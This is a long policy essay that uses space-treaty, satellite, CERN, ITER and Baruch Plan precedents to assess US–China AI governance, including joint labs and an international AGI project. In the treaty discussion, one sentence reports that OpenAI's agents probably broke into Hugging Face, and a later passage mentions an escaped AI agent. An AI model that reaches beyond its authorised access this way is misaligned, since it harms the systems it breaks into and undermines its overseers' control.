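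| AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons | No public evidence | Probably not | Hardly at all |
| AI designed to spread across other people's computers | Perhaps in part | Possibly, as a weapon | Often, but not always who built it |
| Superintelligence | No | Yes | Partly, by watching large data centres |

The Outer Space Treaty precedent most closely fits AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although neither country could inspect the other's command systems, they had little to gain from cheating, because a faulty launch system would endanger the country that owned it.

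Although nobody has built superintelligence in the strict sense, the 1967 treaty offers little guidance on banning it, because both sides badly want it. Companies are investing heavily to make AI more capable, and some governments expect the winner of the race to dominate. A ban would also need careful wording, because the Trump administration uses the term "superintelligence" loosely.

Article VI is the part most worth copying, because it deals with private firms. Under a similar article for AI, the United States and China would answer to each other for what their own firms do, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would have to authorise and continually supervise their AI developers, but each could choose its own method of supervision, which should make the rule easier for such different political systems to accept. The Action Plan calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic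 red tape", so the current US administration would probably object to this duty even if China accepted the same one.

Liability would be harder to apply to AI than it is in space. Canada could identify the satellite that fell on it, but OpenAI needed days to establish that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the two governments might have spent those days accusing each other. A treaty could help by requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, so investigators could trace an attack to its source.

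The one-year notice period for withdrawal also suits space better than AI. China's models are probably only months behind those of the United States, so either country's position could change completely within a year. A government that feared losing the contest might break an AI treaty rather than wait a year to leave it.

The right to visit stations on the Moon was easy to grant because nobody had built any yet. Existing AI data centres hold commercial and military secrets, so their owners would resist opening them to inspectors. Governments might find it easier to agree on inspections for data centres larger than any yet built. They would have to agree soon, because a company that had started building one would have a reason to lobby against inspections.

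## Apollo–Soyuz and the International Space Station

The United States and the Soviet Union never acted on Kennedy's idea of going to the Moon together, but their spacecraft docked in orbit in July 1975. The United States and Russia have since built and run the International Space Station together, and it has stayed in service through Russia's war in Ukraine. In both projects, each country shared the information needed to connect their equipment and kept most of the rest secret. Two scholars now want the United States and China to go much further with AI and build frontier models in a joint laboratory.

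### A docking port that either side could use

NASA's engineers left for talks in Moscow in October 1970 with little encouragement from American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers. *The Partnership*, a NASA history by Edward and Linda Ezell (online copy at Apollo Explorer), reports that these officials predicted the Soviets would talk and talk and then "break our hearts". Fourteen months later the engineers had the outline of a shared design.

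In earlier docking systems, one craft carried a probe and the other a cone to receive it, so two craft with probes could not dock. This was an obstacle to rescue in space, which the project was officially meant to make possible. It also caused a diplomatic problem, because neither country wanted to send the passive ship, the one with the cone.

The engineers gave both ships the same kind of ring, with guides that meshed with those on the other ring. Either could be the active ship, which pushed its ring forward until the guides slid together and latches caught. Shock absorbers took up the impact, an electric winch pulled the ring back, and heavier hooks locked the ships together.

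The Americans proposed four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers, while the Soviets wanted three guides and six electromechanical absorbers. The Americans wanted more absorbers because a hydraulic one might leak and collapse, and the Soviets wanted fewer pairs because an electromechanical pair might jam. The two sides agreed on three guides and let each build whatever absorbers it liked, provided they could take the force. They started from the Soviet design because, as the NASA designer Caldwell Johnson reported, the Americans had little invested in their own.

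President Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, made the project official in May 1972 with an agreement on space cooperation. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the agreement included joint development of the docking mechanism. Joint working groups then slowly settled the details. That July, the chairman of one group complained in his notes that "Translations cannot be trusted". Caldwell Johnson had already concluded that letters and a meeting every two months would not be enough, and that the main designers had to meet often, with the authority to make decisions on the spot.

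### What they revealed, and why nothing followed

Each side had to hand over drawings and performance analyses of its half of the docking system and details of its launch schedules and radio equipment, but neither had to explain how to build its rockets. The Soviets also supplied data on life support, explained the accident that had killed three cosmonauts in 1971, and let American astronauts visit their launch site at Baikonur.

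Many people on both sides still feared that the other would use the project to steal technology. The Hill's *Another Cold War, another space race* (2023) names The New York Times as one of the critics. The docking system gives little support to the American fear, because NASA later bought an improved Soviet-designed port for its space shuttle.

The ships docked on 17 July 1975. Three Americans and two Soviets visited each other's craft, passing through an airlock that NASA had built because the two cabins held different air. Two days later they separated and docked again, this time with Soyuz as the active ship.

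Apollo–Soyuz was the last flight of an Apollo spacecraft, and the shuttle did not fly until 1981. The governments agreed in 1977 to study a shuttle flight to a Soviet station, but the idea faded as relations worsened. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan let the cooperation agreement lapse in protest at martial law in Poland. Hackaday's *The Apollo Soyuz Legacy Lives On Fifty Years Later* (2025) credits the mission with leading directly to the shuttle's visits to the Mir station in the 1990s. This seems generous, since the first shuttle docked with Mir twenty years after Apollo–Soyuz. The engineers had produced a good docking port, but neither country lost anything it relied on when the joint flights stopped.

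### Why Russia joined the station

The space station began as an American project with allied partners. By 1993 it was so far over budget that the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. On 6 December the partners invited Russia to join, and Russia accepted eleven days later.

According to the preamble to the station agreement, published by the Dutch government's site Overheid.nl (1998), Russia was invited because of its experience with Mir and other long flights. American officials also wanted Russia to join because they feared that thousands of rocket engineers, left with little or no pay after the Soviet collapse, would go to work for countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 1992 the Russian authorities had stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

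Washington also used the partnership as an incentive for Russia, which agreed in 1993 to follow international limits on missile exports and not to give India the technology for making a powerful type of rocket engine. NASA paid Russia $400 million for visits to Mir and related work.

This achieved only part of what Washington wanted. Some Russian organisations still helped Iran's missile programme, so in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia. Congress loosened the restriction in 2005 because NASA needed seats on Soyuz. By then the United States depended too much on the partnership to use it to punish Russia.

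The 1993 bargain depended on Russia being poor, so it is a weak guide to dealing with China. Chinese AI researchers have many well-funded employers at home, and Beijing has already rejected most of the American chips it was offered.

### Separate modules, shared survival

Fifteen governments signed the station agreement on 29 January 1998. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) explains that negotiators had to decide whether to treat the station as a single object. They chose not to. Under Article 5, each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps jurisdiction over them and over its own nationals aboard, and nobody owns a fixed percentage of the whole.

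The agreement also lets partners limit the use of detailed design and manufacturing data, but they normally exchange information about interfaces, integration and safety without restriction. An American engineer can therefore learn how a Russian module connects to the station without learning how to build one.

The modules are legally separate, but they can't easily work alone. American solar panels supply most of the power. American gyroscopes control the station's orientation, but Russian thrusters have to take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. Russian engines and cargo ships have also provided most of the boosts that keep the station in orbit. From the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until SpaceX first carried a crew in 2020, only Soyuz could take people there.

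This dependence helped the station survive two crises. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most other contact with the Russian government but continued to cooperate on the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the United States send its astronauts to the station by trampoline, but Soyuz kept carrying them. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Rogozin, by then head of the space agency, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. A month later, a Soyuz brought an American astronaut home on schedule. That July, the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crews.

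The European Space Agency, by contrast, ended its work with Russia on a Mars rover in 2022. The rover was still on the ground, so Europe could delay it and find other suppliers. This suggests that the station partnership survived more because leaving was dangerous and expensive than because working together had made the partners friends.

That protection is weakening. American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit since 2022. Russia has committed to the station until at least 2028 and the other partners until 2030, according to *Politics of the International Space Station*, an encyclopedia article. NASA plans to bring the station down in 2031 if commercial replacements are ready.

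### The law that keeps NASA away from China

China has never been a partner in the station. The Wolf Amendment, part of NASA's annual funding law since 2011, bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities, unless a law specifically allows it. Later versions exempt activities if NASA consults the FBI, certifies that they pose no risk of transferring sensitive technology, and notifies Congress.

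The law still lets NASA work with China in larger international groups. In 2019, with approval from Congress, NASA also used a lunar satellite to observe the landing site of a Chinese probe on the far side of the Moon, according to the South China Morning Post article *To avoid the folly of a US-China space race*. Its author, the retired Chinese colonel Zhou Bo, contrasts American policy with China's offer to open its space station to foreign experiments and astronauts.

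China has kept a crew on that station, Tiangong, almost continuously since 2021. The Wolf Amendment can't have caused China to build it, because Beijing had planned a station since 1992. But because the United States and China use separate stations, neither would lose anything in orbit if relations broke down. They would start a joint AI project without the mutual dependence that protected the American partnership with Russia.

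### A joint laboratory for frontier AI

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose creating a joint lab from scratch. They rule out disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up the science and medicine that might come from it, whereas a country that scraps missiles can spend the money on hospitals.

Software, however, can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could end the race by giving its model to the other side. If both countries received each new model at the same moment, neither would gain a decisive military advantage, and the trailing country would have no reason to attack before its rival's lead grew. In the payoff tables from the first section, simultaneous access reduces the payoff from racing alone.

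A promise to share would not be enough, because a government could hand over a weaker model and hide the better one. Goldstein and Salib want to make hiding pointless by creating the best laboratory in the world. It would merge a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and offer researchers the highest pay. Both governments would put their AI investment into it and give it the largest stock of chips. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the chips used to run finished models (inference compute) roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

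They rely on the laboratory's lead to guard against defection and propose no inspections. This might work against an outsider, but it is much weaker against a member. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model takes 100 units of compute to train, and another 10 would make it far better at hacking. An outsider starting from nothing would need 110 units, while a member that had copied the weights would need only 10. A member's secret project could therefore begin at the laboratory's level and go beyond it.

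Russia and the United States depend on each other to run the International Space Station. If Russia detached its modules, it would lose electricity from the American segment, and the Americans would need new engines. A country that copied a jointly developed AI model would lose nothing, because the copy would work as well in Beijing as in California. A joint laboratory could try to recreate the station partners' mutual dependence by keeping half the model's weights in each country, so that the model ran only when both data centres took part. That would be slow, and either side could still use the model's answers to train another one.

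Splitting compute equally would also be difficult because the United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has about 10%, according to Epoch AI. An equal division of the combined 82% would give each country 41%, so the United States would have to give up more than two-fifths of its compute, most of which is privately owned. If the countries divided only the laboratory's own chips, the United States could still run far more copies than China on its other chips.

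A merged laboratory might also fail to stay ahead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that ITER, a fusion project including the United States, China and Russia, is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. Delay mainly wastes money for ITER, but it would erase the AI laboratory's lead, which is the only protection against cheating.

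Inspectors who checked how each country used its large data centres could fix much of this. But governments that could check each other that well could also enforce limits on frontier training without merging their companies. Goldstein and Salib could fairly answer that limits would still deny both countries the benefits of better AI. Their proposal would then be a way to share those benefits, but only after the two countries had solved verification.

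### Which AI work resembles a docking port

A docking port was safe to share because it revealed little about the rest of the ship. In the early 1960s, Washington had similarly given Moscow the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

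They examine AI safety work for the same quality, asking whether it would speed up dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage. The table applies their analysis to four kinds of work and adds the joint laboratory's model for comparison.

| Work | What the two sides would share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A definition of an incident and a list of facts to report | Each side may shape the standard to suit its own companies |
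| Verification tools | Ways to check claims about chips or training | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Testing software | Programs that run tests on any model | A partner could tamper with it |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Test questions and ways to get a model's best performance | The rival could use them to improve its own model |
| Joint frontier model | The weights | Either side could copy everything |

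Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation is easiest on verification research and shared protocols, including incident standards. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make it harder for anyone to keep a flaw hidden.

Testing AI models carries a risk because the methods can also help developers make the models more capable, including in dangerous ways. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tests, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A good test for hacking ability gives a developer a target to train towards. Governments could avoid much of this risk by exchanging the software that runs the tests and keeping the most sensitive questions private.

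### What the United States and China have done so far

Researchers have cooperated more than governments. Bucknall and colleagues report that China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers in 2017, although most such papers had no foreign author. Their complete figures stop before 2023, so they don't show whether this collaboration survived the recent tightening of controls. In April 2025, American and Chinese researchers were among those who agreed on a list of safety research priorities at a meeting in Singapore. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) describes a later panel of computer scientists from both countries and calls for joint assessment of the risks. These meetings show that scientists can agree on what to study, which is easier than sharing results that a government considers sensitive.

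Daniel Castro argues in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) that the governments could also share research, incident reports and red-team testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. He points out that they would not need the same laws to do this, much as the docking partners did not need the same shock absorbers.

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have yet to settle on a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that refers to "SI incidents" and a Chinese one that refers to "AI incidents". The docking engineers had a similar problem in 1971, when they used several names for the same ring, and they solved it by choosing one. The two governments will also have to define what counts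 as an incident, which matters more than the name.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Reports from the Shenzhen summit nine days later do not mention that the exchange had begun. The main AI result Bessent described afterwards was an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this understanding appears in no written statement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, had already said that the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

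Even a shared format for reporting incidents would require each government to act domestically first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, agree on when to notify each other, and assign technical staff. He also thought the channel would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information.

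Canada faced a smaller version of this problem when it joined the space station. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) lets a minister demand relevant information from private parties and ask a judge to enforce the demand. Anyone who receives confidential information under the agreement generally may not share it without the provider's written consent. A similar American law could let the US government tell China what an escaped AI agent had done without handing over the company's code.

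## Intelsat and CERN as models of shared ownership

Members of Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, jointly owned its satellites and had votes in proportion to what they paid, whereas each partner in the space station owns the modules it supplied. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, also belongs to its member governments, but each has one vote. Advocates of an international AI project have borrowed from both models. Intelsat and CERN worked well among friendly countries, but neither began by giving a rival superpower a share in a technology that other members feared.

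### Why Washington shared its satellites

In his May 1961 speech proposing a Moon landing, Kennedy also committed the United States to a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, attributes this commitment mainly to the Cold War. The United States was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, and a network that reached poor countries might help keep them from becoming communist.

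The telephone company AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, was planning its own satellite network. Its medium-altitude satellites would move across the sky, so each ground station would need expensive equipment to follow them. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so it needs only simpler stations, which poorer countries could afford. AT&T had little reason to prefer this system, because most of its traffic was with Europe.

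Congress therefore created a company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to 1 February 1963. Telephone and telegraph companies could buy half the shares and the public the other half. The president appointed three of the 15 directors.

American officials kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where they expected demands for one vote per country. They dealt with a European bloc and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. On 20 August 1964, two years after Congress acted, governments began signing an interim agreement.

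The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) made Comsat the manager of the joint system. Comsat would buy the best equipment at the best price, and where bids were equally good, it would try to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares. Members could use inventions from this work in the joint system without paying royalties. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets, which could also carry nuclear warheads. The United States could therefore share the satellites and keep the more dangerous technology to itself, a division that would be harder to make with an AI model.

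### How the votes worked

Each Intelsat member had a quota, based on its expected use of the system, that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The initial costs were estimated at $200 million, so Comsat, with a quota of 61%, was due to pay $122 million.

| Member | Quota and votes (%) |
|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
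| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Italy | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.0 |
| Switzerland | 2.0 |
| Ten other European members | 5.7 |

These are the figures in the agreement's annex. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, apparently by mistake.

Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, needed at least 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member, or 73.5 in all. Comsat could pass a budget with only Britain and France, which together had 14.5 votes, but not with only Britain and Canada, which had 12.15. The other members had 39 votes in total, so they could pass nothing without Comsat.

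Comsat needed 12.5 votes beyond its own to pass a budget. The Europeans together had 30.5, while Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5, so a budget would fail if all the Europeans opposed it. For the most urgent decisions about the first satellites, however, the requirement fell after sixty days to 8.5, exactly the number the other three held. Europe could therefore delay the first network for two months but could not stop it unless one of the three took its side.

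In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. They launched their first satellite in April 1965 and had worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

### How the United States lost its majority

The Europeans accepted American control partly because the agreement promised a later renegotiation, and everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink by then. The talks began in 1969. The resulting *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) took effect in February 1973. It gave each government one vote in a new assembly. Votes on the board that ran the system were still weighted, but the American share was capped at 40%. Comsat stopped managing the system in 1979.

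The United States had also tried to protect Intelsat with a 1965 policy that barred American launches of competing communications satellites. When it finally launched the Franco-German satellite Symphonie in 1974, it limited the satellite's commercial use. Europe had its own rocket, Ariane, by 1979. Chip controls may similarly be pushing China to develop its own chips.

Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to support it, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

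### Intersputnik

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in 1964, since the agreement was open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But later members could together hold at most 17% of the votes. Even at that limit, the American share would fall only to 50.6%, so the Soviet Union would have been paying for a system in which an American company had a permanent majority. Soviet officials objected to that company's role, and they had also objected to private operators during the talks on space law.

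The Soviet Union also had little need for Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, and it had its own satellites from 1965. In 1968 it proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which nine communist countries founded in 1971 with one vote each. Intersputnik remained small, and the Soviet Union did not join Intelsat until 1991.

The American strategy succeeded against Intersputnik because countries outside the Soviet bloc had little reason to choose the smaller network. It did not limit what the Soviet Union could build. That limitation would matter more with AI, because a rival project could endanger everyone, while a rival satellite network was only a commercial nuisance.

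### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the comparison. MacAskill, its author, calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and eight other founders would share 15%. Four of them, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with the United States, and the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the treaty's limits, whether or not they join. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but only governments could vote.

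Votes would be allocated by ownership, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement.

The rule that companies can't vote could undo this balance. If companies bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would make up 67.5% of them. The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founders consent separately, which the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits. Intelsat's drafters avoided this problem by always requiring votes from members other than the largest.

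The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for any other training run above 10^27 computing operations. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders could shut them down. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

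The United States would get help with the cost, foreign researchers and a firmer hold on its suppliers. It depends on allies more than it did in 1964, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its allies would get a share of the profits, access to advanced chips and some say over a technology that the United States might otherwise control alone.

Renegotiating later is a weaker plan for AGI than it was for Intelsat. MacAskill would have members agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. The Europeans could wait in 1964 because they expected to catch up. A country that controlled AGI might pull further ahead, leaving its partners with less bargaining power in the second negotiation than in the first. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that growing dominance could make the United States less willing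 to give up influence. The allies would therefore be wise to secure their vetoes and shutdown switches at the start.

### What China would be offered

MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to let it be one. As a member, China could buy shares, earn profits and purchase advanced chips. If it stayed out but kept to the training limit, it would still receive restricted access to the models, some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it broke the limit, members would cut it off from trade in AI.

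In return, China would have to stop training frontier models independently. Even if it bought the entire 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision alone, and none of the data centres would be on its territory. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory, by contrast, would treat the two countries as equals. Access to chips is unlikely to be enough of an incentive, given how few H200s Beijing let in. The promise about sovereignty would matter more, but China would have trouble enforcing it against countries that had AGI.

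MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Intelsat offers some precedent, because the government in Taiwan signed its interim agreement and the People's Republic joined only in 1977, when it took over China's place. By then the United States had lost its majority, and China had no network comparable to Intelsat's, but China is in a much stronger position in AI.

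If China refused to join, the project would become a larger American-led entrant in the race. Forethought argues that the project's greater lead could give it time to pause when development became dangerous. That is an advantage, but a larger lead would also give China more reason to attempt theft or sabotage.

### CERN and ITER

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has about twice as many members. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*, the founders put it in Switzerland because the country was neutral. Under its convention, CERN has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

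CERN's members pay according to national income, but each has one vote on its governing council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has roughly 4% of the votes. A country will accept this imbalance for particle physics, where nobody expects a discovery to make one member dominant. The United States would be much less likely to accept it for frontier AI.

Openness suits CERN because its results pose little danger. CERN and the French company Mistral plan to train a model on particle collisions, and CERN hopes the whole physics community can share the model, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model*. CERN's political neutrality has limits. It ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

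The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea are all members of ITER, which is building a fusion reactor in southern France. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The European Union covers about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. Members contribute most of their share as finished parts instead of money, so their own companies get the work and learn how to make the parts.

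Contributions in kind also make the project hard to manage. Europe and South Korea, for example, are making different sections of the same steel vacuum vessel. In 2022 ITER had to plan repairs after finding that sections already delivered did not align well enough for welding. It also found cracks in cooling pipes. The members had hoped to start the machine in 2016 at a construction cost of about €5 billion. ITER now plans to begin research in 2034, with a more complete machine than it first intended, and cost estimates exceed €20 billion.

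Russia kept delivering parts for ITER after it invaded Ukraine, and the other members kept it in the project. Replacing a supplier of custom-built parts would have been slow. ITER is therefore good evidence that rivals can stay in a civilian project through a crisis, though not that they can build one quickly.

### Many versions of a "CERN for AI"

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of such an organisation and finds no agreement on its purpose. The main disagreement is over whether it would build frontier models.

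*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a safety project that would recruit leading experts, give them plenty of computing power and arrange access to companies' models so they could study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. The project would not need to compete at the frontier. A paper in Lawfare's Digital Social Contract series has a similarly limited aim and argues that an international body is better placed than a national one to research AI's risks.

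According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a CERN for AI could simply provide computing power for large research projects, as CERN provides accelerators for physicists. It could also train frontier models itself. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, goes further in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* and proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project.

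The European version is partly industrial policy. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) proposes an institution that would make Europe more competitive from the start and eventually work on the world's most advanced AI systems. It would cost €30–35 billion over three years and reserve at least a quarter of its resources for basic research on subjects such as how models reach their answers. The proposed members include EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, but not the United States or China. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the Commission's own reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland.

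Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants scientists from many countries to work together on the last steps to AGI, as they do on physics at CERN. He would pair this collaboration with an inspectorate to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. In January 2026 he said that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed to some minimum standards.

By July, Demis Hassabis was proposing something more modest. Semafor reported that he wanted an American standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, he wanted the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. He hoped this would lead to international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American body. Because the plan needs no foreign government's consent, it is easier to start but much less like CERN.

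### Power, theft, ownership and secrecy

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of the countries that created it. MacAskill shares the concern but thinks several governments would restrain one another better than a single government would restrain itself. Shutdown switches and divided model weights would help, but mainly against one founder seizing the project. They would not protect the rest of the world if the founders agreed to abuse it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers an international project more legitimate if its members are democratically accountable and come from every region, but MacAskill's nine founders do not come from every region.

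A single project would also give thieves a single target, but it could still reduce the risk of theft because they would have fewer chances to succeed. Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of having their best model stolen, independently of one another. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Theft would be less likely with a single project if strong security kept its risk below 41%. But a project with ten times the computing power would have a more valuable model to lose, and Forethought admits that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep.

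Ownership is a greater obstacle than it was for Intelsat. In the 1960s the US government had paid for much of the satellite research and owned the only Western rockets that could launch the satellites. Today, AI companies own most of the chips and employ most of the specialists. MacAskill would win them over with contracts and shares, much as Congress gave telephone companies a stake in Comsat. This might work, but it would cost far more. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a 52% share of that would be $520 billion, well above the cost of the whole Apollo programme, even after adjusting for inflation.

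A laboratory that followed CERN's rule of open publication could not keep a frontier model's weights secret. Petropoulos and colleagues propose running open research with universities and companies alongside more secure work by an in-house team. That is sensible for allies, but it would be difficult with both American and Chinese staff, since each government would worry about what the other's researchers learned from the secure work. A laboratory for safety research could leave out the secure work and publish nearly everything, so the two countries could join it without first agreeing on who should own AGI.

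## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946, ten months after dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international ownership and invited the Soviet Union to take part. The United States was then the only country with the bomb. The talks failed by the end of the year, but the proposal remains the closest precedent for a country offering to give up its lead in a dangerous technology.

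### Why inspectors would not be enough

The American proposal began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. The committee asked five consultants for advice. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three industrial executives.

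After seven weeks' work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, the approach that most people who had thought about the problem wanted. Historians usually call their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants' main objection was that peaceful and military work share many of the same steps. A reactor built for power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. They doubted that good scientists would want such a "dreary task", and expected that inspectors who did no research would soon know less than the people they were watching. Each country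 would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work itself.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should own or run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Countries and companies could carry on the safe ones under licence. Only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so the opening of any other uranium mine would be a "red light", and inspectors would not have to work out what the mine was for.

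The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain the raw material, turn it into material for a bomb, or make the weapon. Dangerous activities therefore included uranium mining, enrichment, reactors that make plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. They considered medical tracers and small research reactors safe.

They also counted some large power reactors as safe, provided the fuel was "denatured", or mixed with another form of the same element to make it unsuitable for bombs. They thought a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such reactor into a few weapons. The reliance on denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a State Department press release issued twelve days after the report was published, shows that leading bomb scientists had already met to discuss how much safety denaturing gave. *International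 Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years written for people who work on AI policy, calls denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out.

### Plants in many countries

In 1946 all the big American atomic plants were in the United States, so other countries could rely only on its good intentions. The consultants proposed that the international authority spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, they reasoned, other countries would be protected because they would see the seizure and have similar plants of their own. They did not expect UN guards to prevent a seizure.

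Suppose a country needs a year to make bombs from a plant it has seized. Rivals that notice within a month and take over the plants on their own territory will be only a month behind, while rivals with no plants might be several years behind. Spreading the plants among countries therefore made a seizure less rewarding, and the year needed to make bombs gave everyone else time to respond.

MacAskill's proposed AGI project borrows this idea by putting half its data centres outside the United States. But a government that seized a data centre containing a usable model could run the model the same day, leaving other countries almost no time to respond. That is a good reason to divide the model's encrypted weights among those countries, as he suggests.

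### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. On 14 June Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He kept the international authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining. He also wanted violators punished swiftly, with no country able to veto the punishment in the Security Council.

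The consultants had written that the authority should first take control of raw materials, but they left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and had the United States give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could see the survey results and then withdraw, having given up very little.

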